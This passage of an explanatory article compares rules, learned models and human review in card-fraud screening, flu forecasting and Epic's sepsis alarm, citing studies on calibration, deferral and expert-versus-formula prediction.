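# Combining AI, rules of thumb and human judgement versus fully automated decisions

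## The designs and the argument for combining them

Banks, hospitals, shops and public agencies make huge numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to let a payment through, whether to send a doctor to a bedside, and how much stock to order. An organisation can leave such decisions to its staff, write a rule for them, or use a learned model, a program that makes predictions from patterns in past data. Many organisations mix the three, and researchers call the result a hybrid decision-making system. A design has a human in the loop when a person must decide or approve each case, or each case of a given kind, before the decision takes effect. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case.

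People were asking which arrangement makes the fewest or least serious mistakes before computers existed. Social scientists were comparing formulas with experts in the 1920s, and computer scientists have since turned part of the problem into a calculation of losses. The answer depends heavily on how the work is divided, so it helps to compare different divisions of the work on the same decision.

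### One card payment, five designs

An online shop may lose both the goods and the money if it accepts a fraudulent card payment, but it loses a sale and perhaps a customer if it blocks an honest one. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, sells a screening service called Radar. Radar's documentation shows most of the possible designs in everyday use.

The simplest design is a written rule alone. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sets out the format, an action followed by a condition, as in "block the payment if the card comes from outside the shop's country". Such a rule is a heuristic. It uses little information, anyone can read it, and it works before the shop has any fraud on record. Stripe warns that a badly set rule may block a large number of legitimate payments, and it lets a shop first run a new rule in "shadow", where the software reports what the rule would have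 done without doing it. If no person looks at the payment, a blocking rule is full automation without a learned model.

In a second design, a model advises and a person decides. The model gives every payment a risk score, and an employee reads the score, looks at the order and accepts or refuses. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, calls this human oversight and describes it as the simplest and most widely used arrangement. The drawback when there are many payments is that somebody has to look at each one.

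Routing avoids that expense. The model decides the cases in which its confidence is high and passes the others to a person, which computer scientists also call deferral. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes an example that scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score below 65. Payments between 65 and 74 count as elevated risk and, on some plans, can go to a queue for a person to review. Unlike in pure routing, a queued payment still goes to the card issuer for authorisation while it awaits review, so a reviewer who finds fraud may have to refund the payment rather than stop it.

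That comes close to a fourth design, in which the model accepts and blocks payments by itself while an analyst looks over the results and steps in when something seems wrong. The analyst can correct a decision only after it has taken effect. A shop that finds Stripe has blocked a good customer can put that customer on an allow list for future payments, but doing so does not retry the blocked one, so the sale is lost unless the customer tries again.

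Under full automation with a learned model, nobody looks at individual payments, but people still choose what the system should aim for. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* describes replacing the fixed rule for the highest-risk payments with software that manages the blocking threshold automatically. The shop picks one of three goals, ranging from strict protection to maximum revenue. Scale pushes companies toward automation, and Stripe has reported that larger companies review a smaller fraction of their transactions by hand.

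### Four premises

The argument for combining models, rules and people rests on four claims, any of which may be false in a particular shop or hospital:

1. Learned models err more in unfamiliar cases.
2. People sometimes hold private information, meaning facts about the case that the model lacks.
3. Simple rules hold up where data are thin.
4. It is possible to sort the cases in advance, so that each goes to whichever of the three handles it best.

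The claim about unfamiliar cases has good support. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, observes that statistical predictions lose accuracy as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they have stopped working well. A shop has the same problem when it starts selling in a new country or when a fraud ring invents a new method. The shop could refute the claim for its own model by comparing error rates on new and familiar kinds of payment and finding no gap. But a gap would not settle much by itself, because Recht also points out that when new cases behave in a way completely unlike past ones, an expert can predict them no better than a formula can. The shop would need to compare how the person and the model do on the same unfamiliar cases.

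Stripe concedes that a shop "might have additional information about a payment" because it has dealt with the customer. For example, the owner may have just spoken on the phone to a regular buyer who is travelling, which explains the foreign address. The shop can test whether such private information improves decisions by collecting the overrides, the cases in which staff departed from what the system proposed, and checking how often staff were right. If they did no better than the model on those payments, either they knew nothing useful or their other mistakes cancelled the benefit.

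The classic evidence for simple rules comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes tried to predict how highly University of Oregon faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students, using each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity. A regression model, which estimates from the data how much weight to give each factor, made predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings when tested on students it had not seen (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Giving all three factors equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, though only 23 of the students had usable committee ratings.

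With so few students, the difference between 0.38 and 0.48 could be luck. The explanation for it is better supported, because other researchers had reproduced it in computer simulations. Fitted weights are unstable when the sample is small, and Dawes estimated that they can need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. A learned model that regularly beat the simple rule on new cases despite a very short record would refute the premise. The premise also doesn't hold where records are long. Stripe's model uses hundreds of risk factors and data from a whole network of businesses, so a lack of data is no reason to prefer a one-line rule there.

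The claim that the cases can be sorted is the most important of the four and the least certain. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting, regardless of whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. According to Punzi and colleagues, the model therefore shows false high confidence, which leads users to overestimate its competence. An organisation can test its own model by ranking past cases by the model's stated confidence. If errors are as common near the top of the ranking as near the bottom, confidence is useless for sorting. Sorting can also fail because the cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the person who receives them. Punzi and colleagues think nobody has thoroughly investigated how much a model's ability to abstain helps the people who work with it, although researchers have tried a form of routing on people doing fact-checking.

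Listing the strengths of humans and machines is therefore not enough to justify combining them. Even if a model handles unusual payments badly and a shopkeeper has information the model lacks, the combination may still perform worse than the model alone, because the unusual payments never reach the shopkeeper or because the shopkeeper also interferes with ordinary ones.

### Meehl, Dawes and the broken leg

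The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case against the expert in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered only cases where an experienced clinician and a mechanical rule use the same fixed data to predict which of a small set of outcomes will occur. The rule is based on how often each outcome followed in the past. According to Recht's summary, Meehl concluded that the statistical rule would never do worse than the clinician.

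The earliest study Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess then compared a cut-off of ten factors with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time for the score, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 51% of the time for the score, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The score roughly matched the better psychiatrist on both measures and covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

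Later tallies also show that formulas usually match or beat experts, though many of the results are close. Recht cites a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods won by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the results were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

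Recht's explanation is that agreeing to score by averages nearly decides the contest. Suppose 1,000 payments look identical in the data and 30 of them are fraudulent. Anyone who sees only those data has no reason to treat one payment differently from another, so the task is to find the single probability that scores best across the group. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting fraud as 1 and no fraud as 0. If a share q of the group is fraudulent and the forecaster states s for each payment, the average score is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s². Lower is better, and the score is lowest when s = q, here 3%. Counting past cases is the natural way to estimate q. An expert with the same data can match a good count but cannot beat the true rate, so long as the future resembles the past.

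To beat the formula, then, the expert needs information that isn't in the data. Meehl gave a famous example. A table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table still gives 90%, while anyone who knows about the leg puts the chance near zero. The leg justifies overriding the table because the table doesn't account for it and because it makes the outcome almost certain. In the card example, a phone call with a known customer may justify an override in the same way, but unease about the size of the order does not, since the model already includes the amount.

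Meehl allowed that clinicians may be good at spotting broken legs, but he wanted evidence of it. He argued that when an expert claims a case is different, someone should check how often the expert's past claims of this kind were right, and ignore the claim if that record is worse than the table's. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. His demand for evidence about overrides as a class applies to a fraud team as well as to a clinic.

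Dawes added that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but poor at combining what they have recorded. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted a set of features, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression model that combined the features the doctors had noted did. Even a formula that imitates an expert tends to beat the expert, because it applies the expert's policy without the day-to-day variation. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, such formulas beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. Bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies looked like an exception, because they were right 74% of the time and the formulas that imitated them 72%, but most of the formulas did better than the officers after Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios.

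People still choose and record the inputs, but they no longer carry out the last step. Recht stresses that Meehl never proposed doing without clinicians and thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

Collins (2024) puts the objection more bluntly in *Human-AI collaboration*, concluding that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks such as judging job applications. He re-examined an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 applications, some of them with advice from an AI. By Collins's reading, recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The better of two AI advisers was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who had its advice were right only about 74% of the time. On balance, departing from the advice made recruiters less accurate. Collins worked these figures out from a regression table in an unpublished paper,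 and he doubts that all of the paper's findings would replicate. However, older studies show the same pattern, and the average result of a meta-analysis of 106 experiments is in the same direction.

The experiment is evidence specifically against having a model advise a person on every case. The recruiters could overrule the AI even where it was almost certainly right, and because they were judging from résumés, they had little chance of finding a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model didn't account for. A system that referred only the doubtful applications to them would have given them far fewer chances to do harm. Whether it would have referred the right ones depends on how reliable the model's confidence was.

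### Calibration and the routing rule

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out true. The shop can check this from its records by grouping past decisions by stated confidence and calculating the share that were correct in each group. A model can be calibrated without being skilful. If the base rate of fraud (its frequency among all payments) is 1%, a model that gives every payment a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with routing, because it gives no basis for reviewing one payment before another. Not every score is a probability. Stripe presents its score from 0 to 99 as an indicator of risk, so a shop would have to test it against actual outcomes before reading 75 as a 75% chance of fraud.

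With calibrated probabilities, the choice between automating a case and sending it to a person becomes arithmetic. Let a wrong decision cost L and a human review cost r, and let the reviewer err with probability h on cases of this kind. Write p for the model's true chance of being right. Automating the case costs (1 − p)L on average. Review costs r + hL, the reviewer's time plus the reviewer's own mistakes. Review is the cheaper choice when

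(1 − p)L > r + hL,

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < 1 − h − r/L.

Suppose an error costs $500, a review costs $10 and reviewers get 8% of these cases wrong. The cut-off is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.90. Review costs $50 per case whatever the model's confidence, and the cost of automating depends on p:

| Model's true chance of being right | Expected cost of automating | Expected cost of review |
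|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $5 | $50 |
| 0.95 | $25 | $50 |
| 0.90 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.85 | $75 | $50 |
| 0.70 | $150 | $50 |

If the model is overconfident, its reported confidence in a decision on a payment might be 0.95 when its true chance of being right is 0.85. Because 0.95 is above the cut-off, the system automates the case, at an expected loss of $75, when review would have cost $50. The expected loss calculated from the reported confidence is only $25, so the routing doesn't alert anyone to the problem. If the model had been used only for advice, a person would have seen the payment, though with a misleading 0.95 beside it.

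Miscalibration costs money here only when it moves a case across the cut-off. If a model reports 0.99 confidence when the true probability of a correct answer is 0.93, the case is still routed correctly. Underconfidence can also cost money. If the model reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.95, the case goes to a $50 review to avoid an expected loss of $25.

The formula also explains some common business rules. Stripe gives the example of a custom rule that sends payments above $500 to review and automatically allows those under $5. If a mistake on a $5 payment costs $5 and a review costs $10, the cut-off falls below zero, and a review always costs more than it could save, however unsure the model is. A crude rule based on amounts therefore captures much of the calculation without using probabilities.

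*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form for two models in sequence, the second of which takes more compute. The first model should pass a case on when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking. The paper also shows that using only the first decider's confidence, as the single cut-off of 0.90 does, is safe if the second decider's error rate is the same on every case. It can go wrong if the second decider is a specialist, good on some cases and poor on others, as human reviewers plausibly are. For example, if the earlier payment with a true p of 0.85 belongs to a type on which reviewers err 20% of the time, review now costs 10 + 100 = $110 and automating costs $75, so the doubtful case should stay with the model.

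Jitkrittum and colleagues found two further weaknesses. When the recorded outcomes are unreliable, low confidence may lead the system to refer cases that nobody could get right. When the data have changed since training, the confidence scores can become unreliable along with the predictions. This second weakness is a problem for the argument for combining, because unfamiliar cases are the ones where human review is meant to help most.

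Staff time is also limited. In the analysis by Jitkrittum and colleagues, a ceiling on the share of cases passed on is equivalent to a higher cost for each one, so a fraud team with a full queue should act as if r had risen and lower its cut-off. With several reviewers, the team must also decide who gets which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an analyst who is better than every colleague at everything. A rule that always picks the most accurate decider would send that analyst every case, but the analyst's time is better spent on the hardest ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) builds workload limits into a routing method, along with different costs for letting fraud through and for blocking an honest customer. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average,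 but the nine-member teams of analysts were simulated, so the figure doesn't measure how tired or distracted people would have done.

Fraud adds a difficulty that no formula removes, because a shop learns that a payment was fraudulent only if it let the payment through. When the model blocks an honest customer, no record shows the mistake, so the shop can't check the model's calibration on blocked payments. Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure its models and gather data for later ones, presumably in part for this reason.

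## Flu forecasts: a learned model, a one-line rule and the two together

Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The figure arrives a week or two late, so health officials would like an estimate for the current week. Researchers have compared estimates from a learned model, a one-line rule and a mixture of the two by checking them against the official figure once it is published. No one judges the individual forecasts in any of these designs, so the comparison shows what a simple rule can add to a model without human judgement.

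### Google Flu Trends

People who feel ill often search the web before they see a doctor, so Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends to estimate the current week's flu visits from searches. They started with 50 million search queries, looked for those that had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and combined 45 of them in a linear formula. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google Flu Trends' estimates for 2007–08 had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. It also points out that correlation ignores a constant error. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each forecast is 10 too low.

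The engineers compared those 50 million queries with only 1,152 official data points, so many queries were bound to fit by coincidence or because they followed the same seasons. Searches about high school basketball, for example, fitted well because American schools play it during flu season. The engineers removed such searches by hand, but the model still partly tracked winter rather than illness. It underestimated swine flu when it spread in the summer of 2009, outside the usual season.

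Google responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. The new version's estimates were instead too high, in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015.

Google's engineers suspected that news reports about flu had led healthy people to search for it. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues, who analysed the failure in 2014, thought this could explain only part of the error, because the overestimates had lasted more than two years and the model had worked during earlier flu scares. They suspected changes to Google's own search engine, which by June 2011 was suggesting additional search terms and by February 2012 was offering possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased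 flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. Lazer's team found that searches for flu treatments closely tracked the model's errors, which fits this explanation, but Google never published the search terms in the model, so nobody outside the company could confirm it.

### A rule that repeats the last count

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness this week will equal the latest official figure. If the CDC reports 3% for last week, the forecast for this week is 3%. The test covered every week for which Google Flu Trends estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends was off by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions.

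The comparison was slightly unfair to Google because the rule used the CDC's final, revised counts, which nobody had at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated it with the first-published counts, for the weeks when these were available. The rule's lead was smaller but still clear, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for Google.

The rule did well because flu levels usually change only a little from week to week, so the latest count contains most of the information needed. Lazer's team found that even three-week-old official data projected current flu better than Google's model. The rule also didn't depend on how people search or on any assumption about when flu should arrive. In the summer of 2009, its error was only the amount flu had changed since the last report.

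The rule's weakness is that it lags behind sudden rises. If flu visits jump from 2% to 4% in a week, the rule still forecasts 2%, and it forecasts 4% only after the official count reaches 4%. Its low average error is therefore little help to a hospital that needs to find extra beds before a wave arrives.

There is some dispute about why the rule did better. Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. Their results partly support her. A rule that copies the figure from the same week a year earlier is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73, far worse than Google's. A regression with two weights, refitted every week, did about as well as the recency rule. The successful methods all used the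 newest official count. In a reply to the commentaries, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) proposed a second heuristic that also uses the latest trend.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a general explanation for why a crude rule can beat a flexible model. Imagine training the same method many times, each time on a different sample of past data. Bias is the gap between its average prediction and the true value. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Leaving aside random noise that no method can predict,

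average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true share of flu visits next week is 3%. A fixed rule predicts 2.7% whatever data anyone trains on, because it has nothing to fit. A flexible model is right on average, but its prediction depends on which past seasons went into it:

| Method | Predictions from three training samples (%) | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
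| Fixed rule | 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Flexible model, little data | 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Flexible model, more data | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Although the rule is always wrong, it forecasts flu more accurately than the learned model until the model has enough data to make stable predictions. Equal weights beat fitted ones in Dawes's study of graduate students for the same reason.

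*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that large models were often best at forecasting flu-like illness. For hospital admissions, which had only three years of data, a small neural network did best among the models trained on admissions alone.

The calculation assumes that the future resembles the training data, but this assumption failed for Google Flu Trends. More data from 2003 to 2007 would have reduced the variance but could not have captured the effects of a later redesign of the search engine. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say that it is hard to work out how much each problem contributed, partly because Google kept the algorithm secret.

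### Adding the model to the official counts

Google Flu Trends did contain useful information. It used searches from the current week, which no official count yet covered. Lazer's team tested whether a forecast could use both, and measured the errors on weeks that had played no part in fitting the formulas:

| Forecast | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
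| Older CDC counts with a seasonal adjustment | 0.311 |
| Both together, with Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

Combining Google's model with the official data produced less than half the error of the model alone and about a quarter less error than the official data alone. All the differences were statistically significant.

The formula can use the recent errors to correct a model that has drifted. If Google's estimates have been running two percentage points above the official count and this week's estimate is 6%, the formula can treat it as closer to 4%. The searches still add recent information that the official data lack.

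This is direct evidence for combining a learned model with a simple forecast, but the simple forecast was a regression on older counts with a seasonal adjustment, which is more elaborate than repeating the last figure. The test also used past data, and Lazer's team already knew that Google's model had drifted when they chose to include its errors.

Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. If two forecasts are right on average, have the same variance and have unrelated errors, their average has half the variance of either. If their errors are always identical, averaging them doesn't improve accuracy.

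### Do simple rules still compete?

The CDC now runs a challenge called FluSight, in which outside teams submit weekly forecasts of flu hospital admissions. It scores them against a baseline that carries the last value forward, which is essentially the recency rule with a margin of uncertainty. Only six of 23 models beat this baseline in 2021–22. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline beat nine of the 28 models submitted in 2023–24. The CDC's combined forecast, which takes the median of many submitted forecasts, beat 27 of the 28, but it failed to predict how fast admissions would rise in November 2023 and fall in January 2024.

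A one-line rule still beats many specialist models, but no longer the best ones. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) looked at ten seasons up to 2024–25 and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning in the earlier seasons, but not consistently in the recent ones. The CDC's combined forecast was among the top performers every year. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports similar results from 26 European countries over two winters. The combined forecast beat the last-value rule in most countries and weeks, although its ranges tended to be too narrow.

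A single model's performance can vary a lot from year to year. InfluPaint, a generative AI model that treats an epidemic season as a picture to complete, did about 10% worse than the baseline in 2023–24, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). It was also badly overconfident, as the ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time did so only 72% of the time. After its developers refined the training data and the algorithm, it was among the top models in 2024–25.

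*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program and a search procedure picks the best-scoring versions to develop further. In a test on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, the system's average error score was 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast (lower is better). It chose a new model for each forecasting period based on results from the preceding six weeks, so it could adapt in a way that Google Flu Trends could not. Some of its programs combined the methods of two existing forecasting teams.

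Tests on past seasons can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may benefit from data corrections made later. Live forecasts are better evidence, and Google began submitting them for flu in November 2025. Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. The biostatistician who runs the leaderboards is a consultant on the project, but the forecasts were on record before the outcomes were known. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) shows that Google's model is also one of those used to produce the official forecast.

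Forecasters still combine recent counts with a faster signal, though that signal is not always search data. Delphi (2025), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, built a model that uses hospital admissions and emergency-department visits from one and two weeks earlier. The emergency-department visits improved its forecasts more than Google's symptom-search data or wastewater measurements did.

However, adding another source does not always help. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) mixed the CDC's combined flu forecast with the odds on Polymarket, a betting site where people can use any news or local knowledge, and tried every possible weighting across 16 weekly markets. On two of three accuracy measures, the odds had no weight in the best mixture, and on the third the gain was negligible. For measles, a standard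 time-series formula that used only past case counts was more accurate than the bettors in every month from January to April 2026. There was little trading, so a busier market might do better, and the study covers only one site and one flu season.

The bettors also made an error that a one-line rule in code could have fixed by removing impossible outcomes. They were betting on the season's running total of flu hospitalisations, which can only rise, yet in the first market they put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the one already reported.

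Some health agencies leave this kind of check to people. In England, staff decide each week which models are plausible enough to include in the official combined forecast. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that their selections did about as well as combinations fitted after the season. This suggests that the staff's choices did not make the forecast much worse, but it does not show that they chose models better than a fixed rule would have.

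### Rules before and after a model

Companies build similar hybrids to screen payments, posts and server logs, and they tend to start with the rule. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Martin Zinkevich tells engineers not to be afraid to launch a product without machine learning. An app shop with no data can rank apps by number of installs, and a spam filter can block publishers that have sent spam before. Where machine learning would double performance, Zinkevich says, "a heuristic will get you 50% of the way there". That figure is an engineer's rule of thumb, not a measurement. Once a team has data and a clear aim, Zinkevich recommends moving to machine learning, because a complicated heuristic is harder to maintain than a model.

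The old rules can still be useful after that. A rule can run before the model, as when a spam filter blocks a blacklisted sender without running the model. Engineers can also feed the rule's result into the model as an input, or split the rule into its parts and let the model weight each one. Or they can build the rule into what the model learns to predict, for example by multiplying an app's downloads by its average star rating so that the model favours quality as well as popularity.

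Rules can also act after the model, in what Zinkevich calls a policy layer. A model might rank posts by quality while a separate rule removes any post with more than three spam votes. Zinkevich separates the two because spammers constantly change their methods, and a quality model that had to keep adapting to them would get worse at ranking honest posts. The rules that shops add to Stripe's fraud score work similarly.

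The bank Monzo built software that directs customers' chats to specialist staff, using rules first. *Combining rule engines and machine learning* explains that a customer who opens a chat from a help article about bank statements probably needs a bank statement, so a rule can route that chat. When no rule matches, a learned model tries to infer the topic from the message. Monzo also tried, without success, to feed the results of rules into a model that recommended help articles.

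Engineers at Salesforce used both rules and learned models to detect faults in computer systems. Rules handle simple checks, such as whether processor use is below 90%, and learned models compare more complicated behaviour with its history. Cagrici's *How We Built an Automated Anomaly Detection System onto a Streaming Pipeline* reports that the average time to detect a problem and its cause fell from days to minutes. However, the company also switched from processing data in batches to processing them continuously, which would have shortened the delay by itself, so it is unclear how much the mixture of rules and models contributed.

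### How the layers fail

Rules become outdated. A rule that blocks payments from a particular country may stop a fraud ring this year but turn away honest customers next year, after the ring has moved on. The shop's records of blocked payments would not show the change. How much harm a rule does depends on how many people it affects and whether anyone checks the results, as Australia found with its Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments. Giving each rule an owner and an expiry date would at least force someone to review it.

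Rules also conflict. Monzo had one rule that reserved chats for specialists and another that opened them to other staff when the customer had waited too long. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority. Some systems apply rules in order and stop at the first match, so moving a rule up the list can change decisions unrelated to the reason for the move. Others apply every rule and then need a way to resolve conflicts. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 rules form 4,950, which helps explain why Zinkevich calls complex heuristics unmaintainable.

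Putting a rule before a model changes which cases the model receives. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy chats and 70% of hard ones, and four in five chats are easy. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If rules then take all the easy chats, the same model is right on only 70% of the chats it receives. A team that still uses the 90% figure to decide which cases to automate will automate too many. It needs to test the model, and preferably train it, on the cases the rules don't handle.

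A model's decline is hard to notice when patches make up for it. Say a fraud model catches 80 of every 100 fraudulent payments, and after a year it catches only 60. Staff see some of the frauds getting through and write rules that catch 22 of the 40 it misses. The system now catches 82, so the manager's chart shows a slight improvement. When the fraudsters change tactics and the new rules stop working, the total drops toward 60. Google's engineers did something similar when they deleted the basketball searches, which removed an obvious error but left a model that still partly tracked winter rather than flu.

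Learned models are prone to this because they often decline gradually. Zinkevich describes a data table at Google's app store that nobody had updated for six months. The store kept working, and refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%. To catch such a decline, a team has to record the model's output even where a rule makes the decision, and score the two separately. It can also keep the original heuristic running in the background and investigate the model whenever the heuristic starts to outperform it.

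## Sepsis alarms in hospitals: suggestions that staff learn to ignore

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors can start antibiotics and fluids within minutes, but it is hard to know when to do so, because a fast pulse or low blood pressure has many other causes and the diagnosis often becomes certain only later.

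Many hospitals therefore use software to look for early signs of sepsis. The most widely used learned model comes from Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic records of about half of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses information such as a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medication to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert on screen and decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

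A sepsis alarm, like a fraud score shown to an analyst, leaves the decision to a person. But the alarm interrupts a nurse who is doing other work, whereas the analyst is working through a queue of doubtful payments. The alarm also helps a patient only if somebody responds, while a flu forecast can be scored against the official count whether or not anyone acts on it.

### Version 1 and Epic's reply

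Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alarm, they would have needed to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

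Researchers usually measure the performance of such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63.

Singh traced the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already begun treatment. Later work at the same university supports this explanation. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.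 *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the figures as 87% over the whole stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The argument for combining people with models depends on each having information the other lacks. Much of the sepsis model's information came from the doctors, so its alarms often repeated what they already suspected.

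Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital does before it switches the model on. Epic argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 septic patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

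A hospital might accept many false alarms to find those 183 patients, but the model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 38 for each of the 183. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds.

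Epic has a better argument when it compares its model with older alarms. Many hospitals had relied on SIRS, a checklist of signs such as fever and a fast pulse, which many patients without sepsis also meet. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says that in the company's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than such methods and caught a larger share of sepsis cases. But Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that version 1 caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

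### Version 2: a better model and mostly false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after each had switched to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Version 1 kept running unseen in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics,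 a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis).

Most of the alarms were false all the same. To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of septic patients before they met the criteria for sepsis:

| Health system | Threshold score | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
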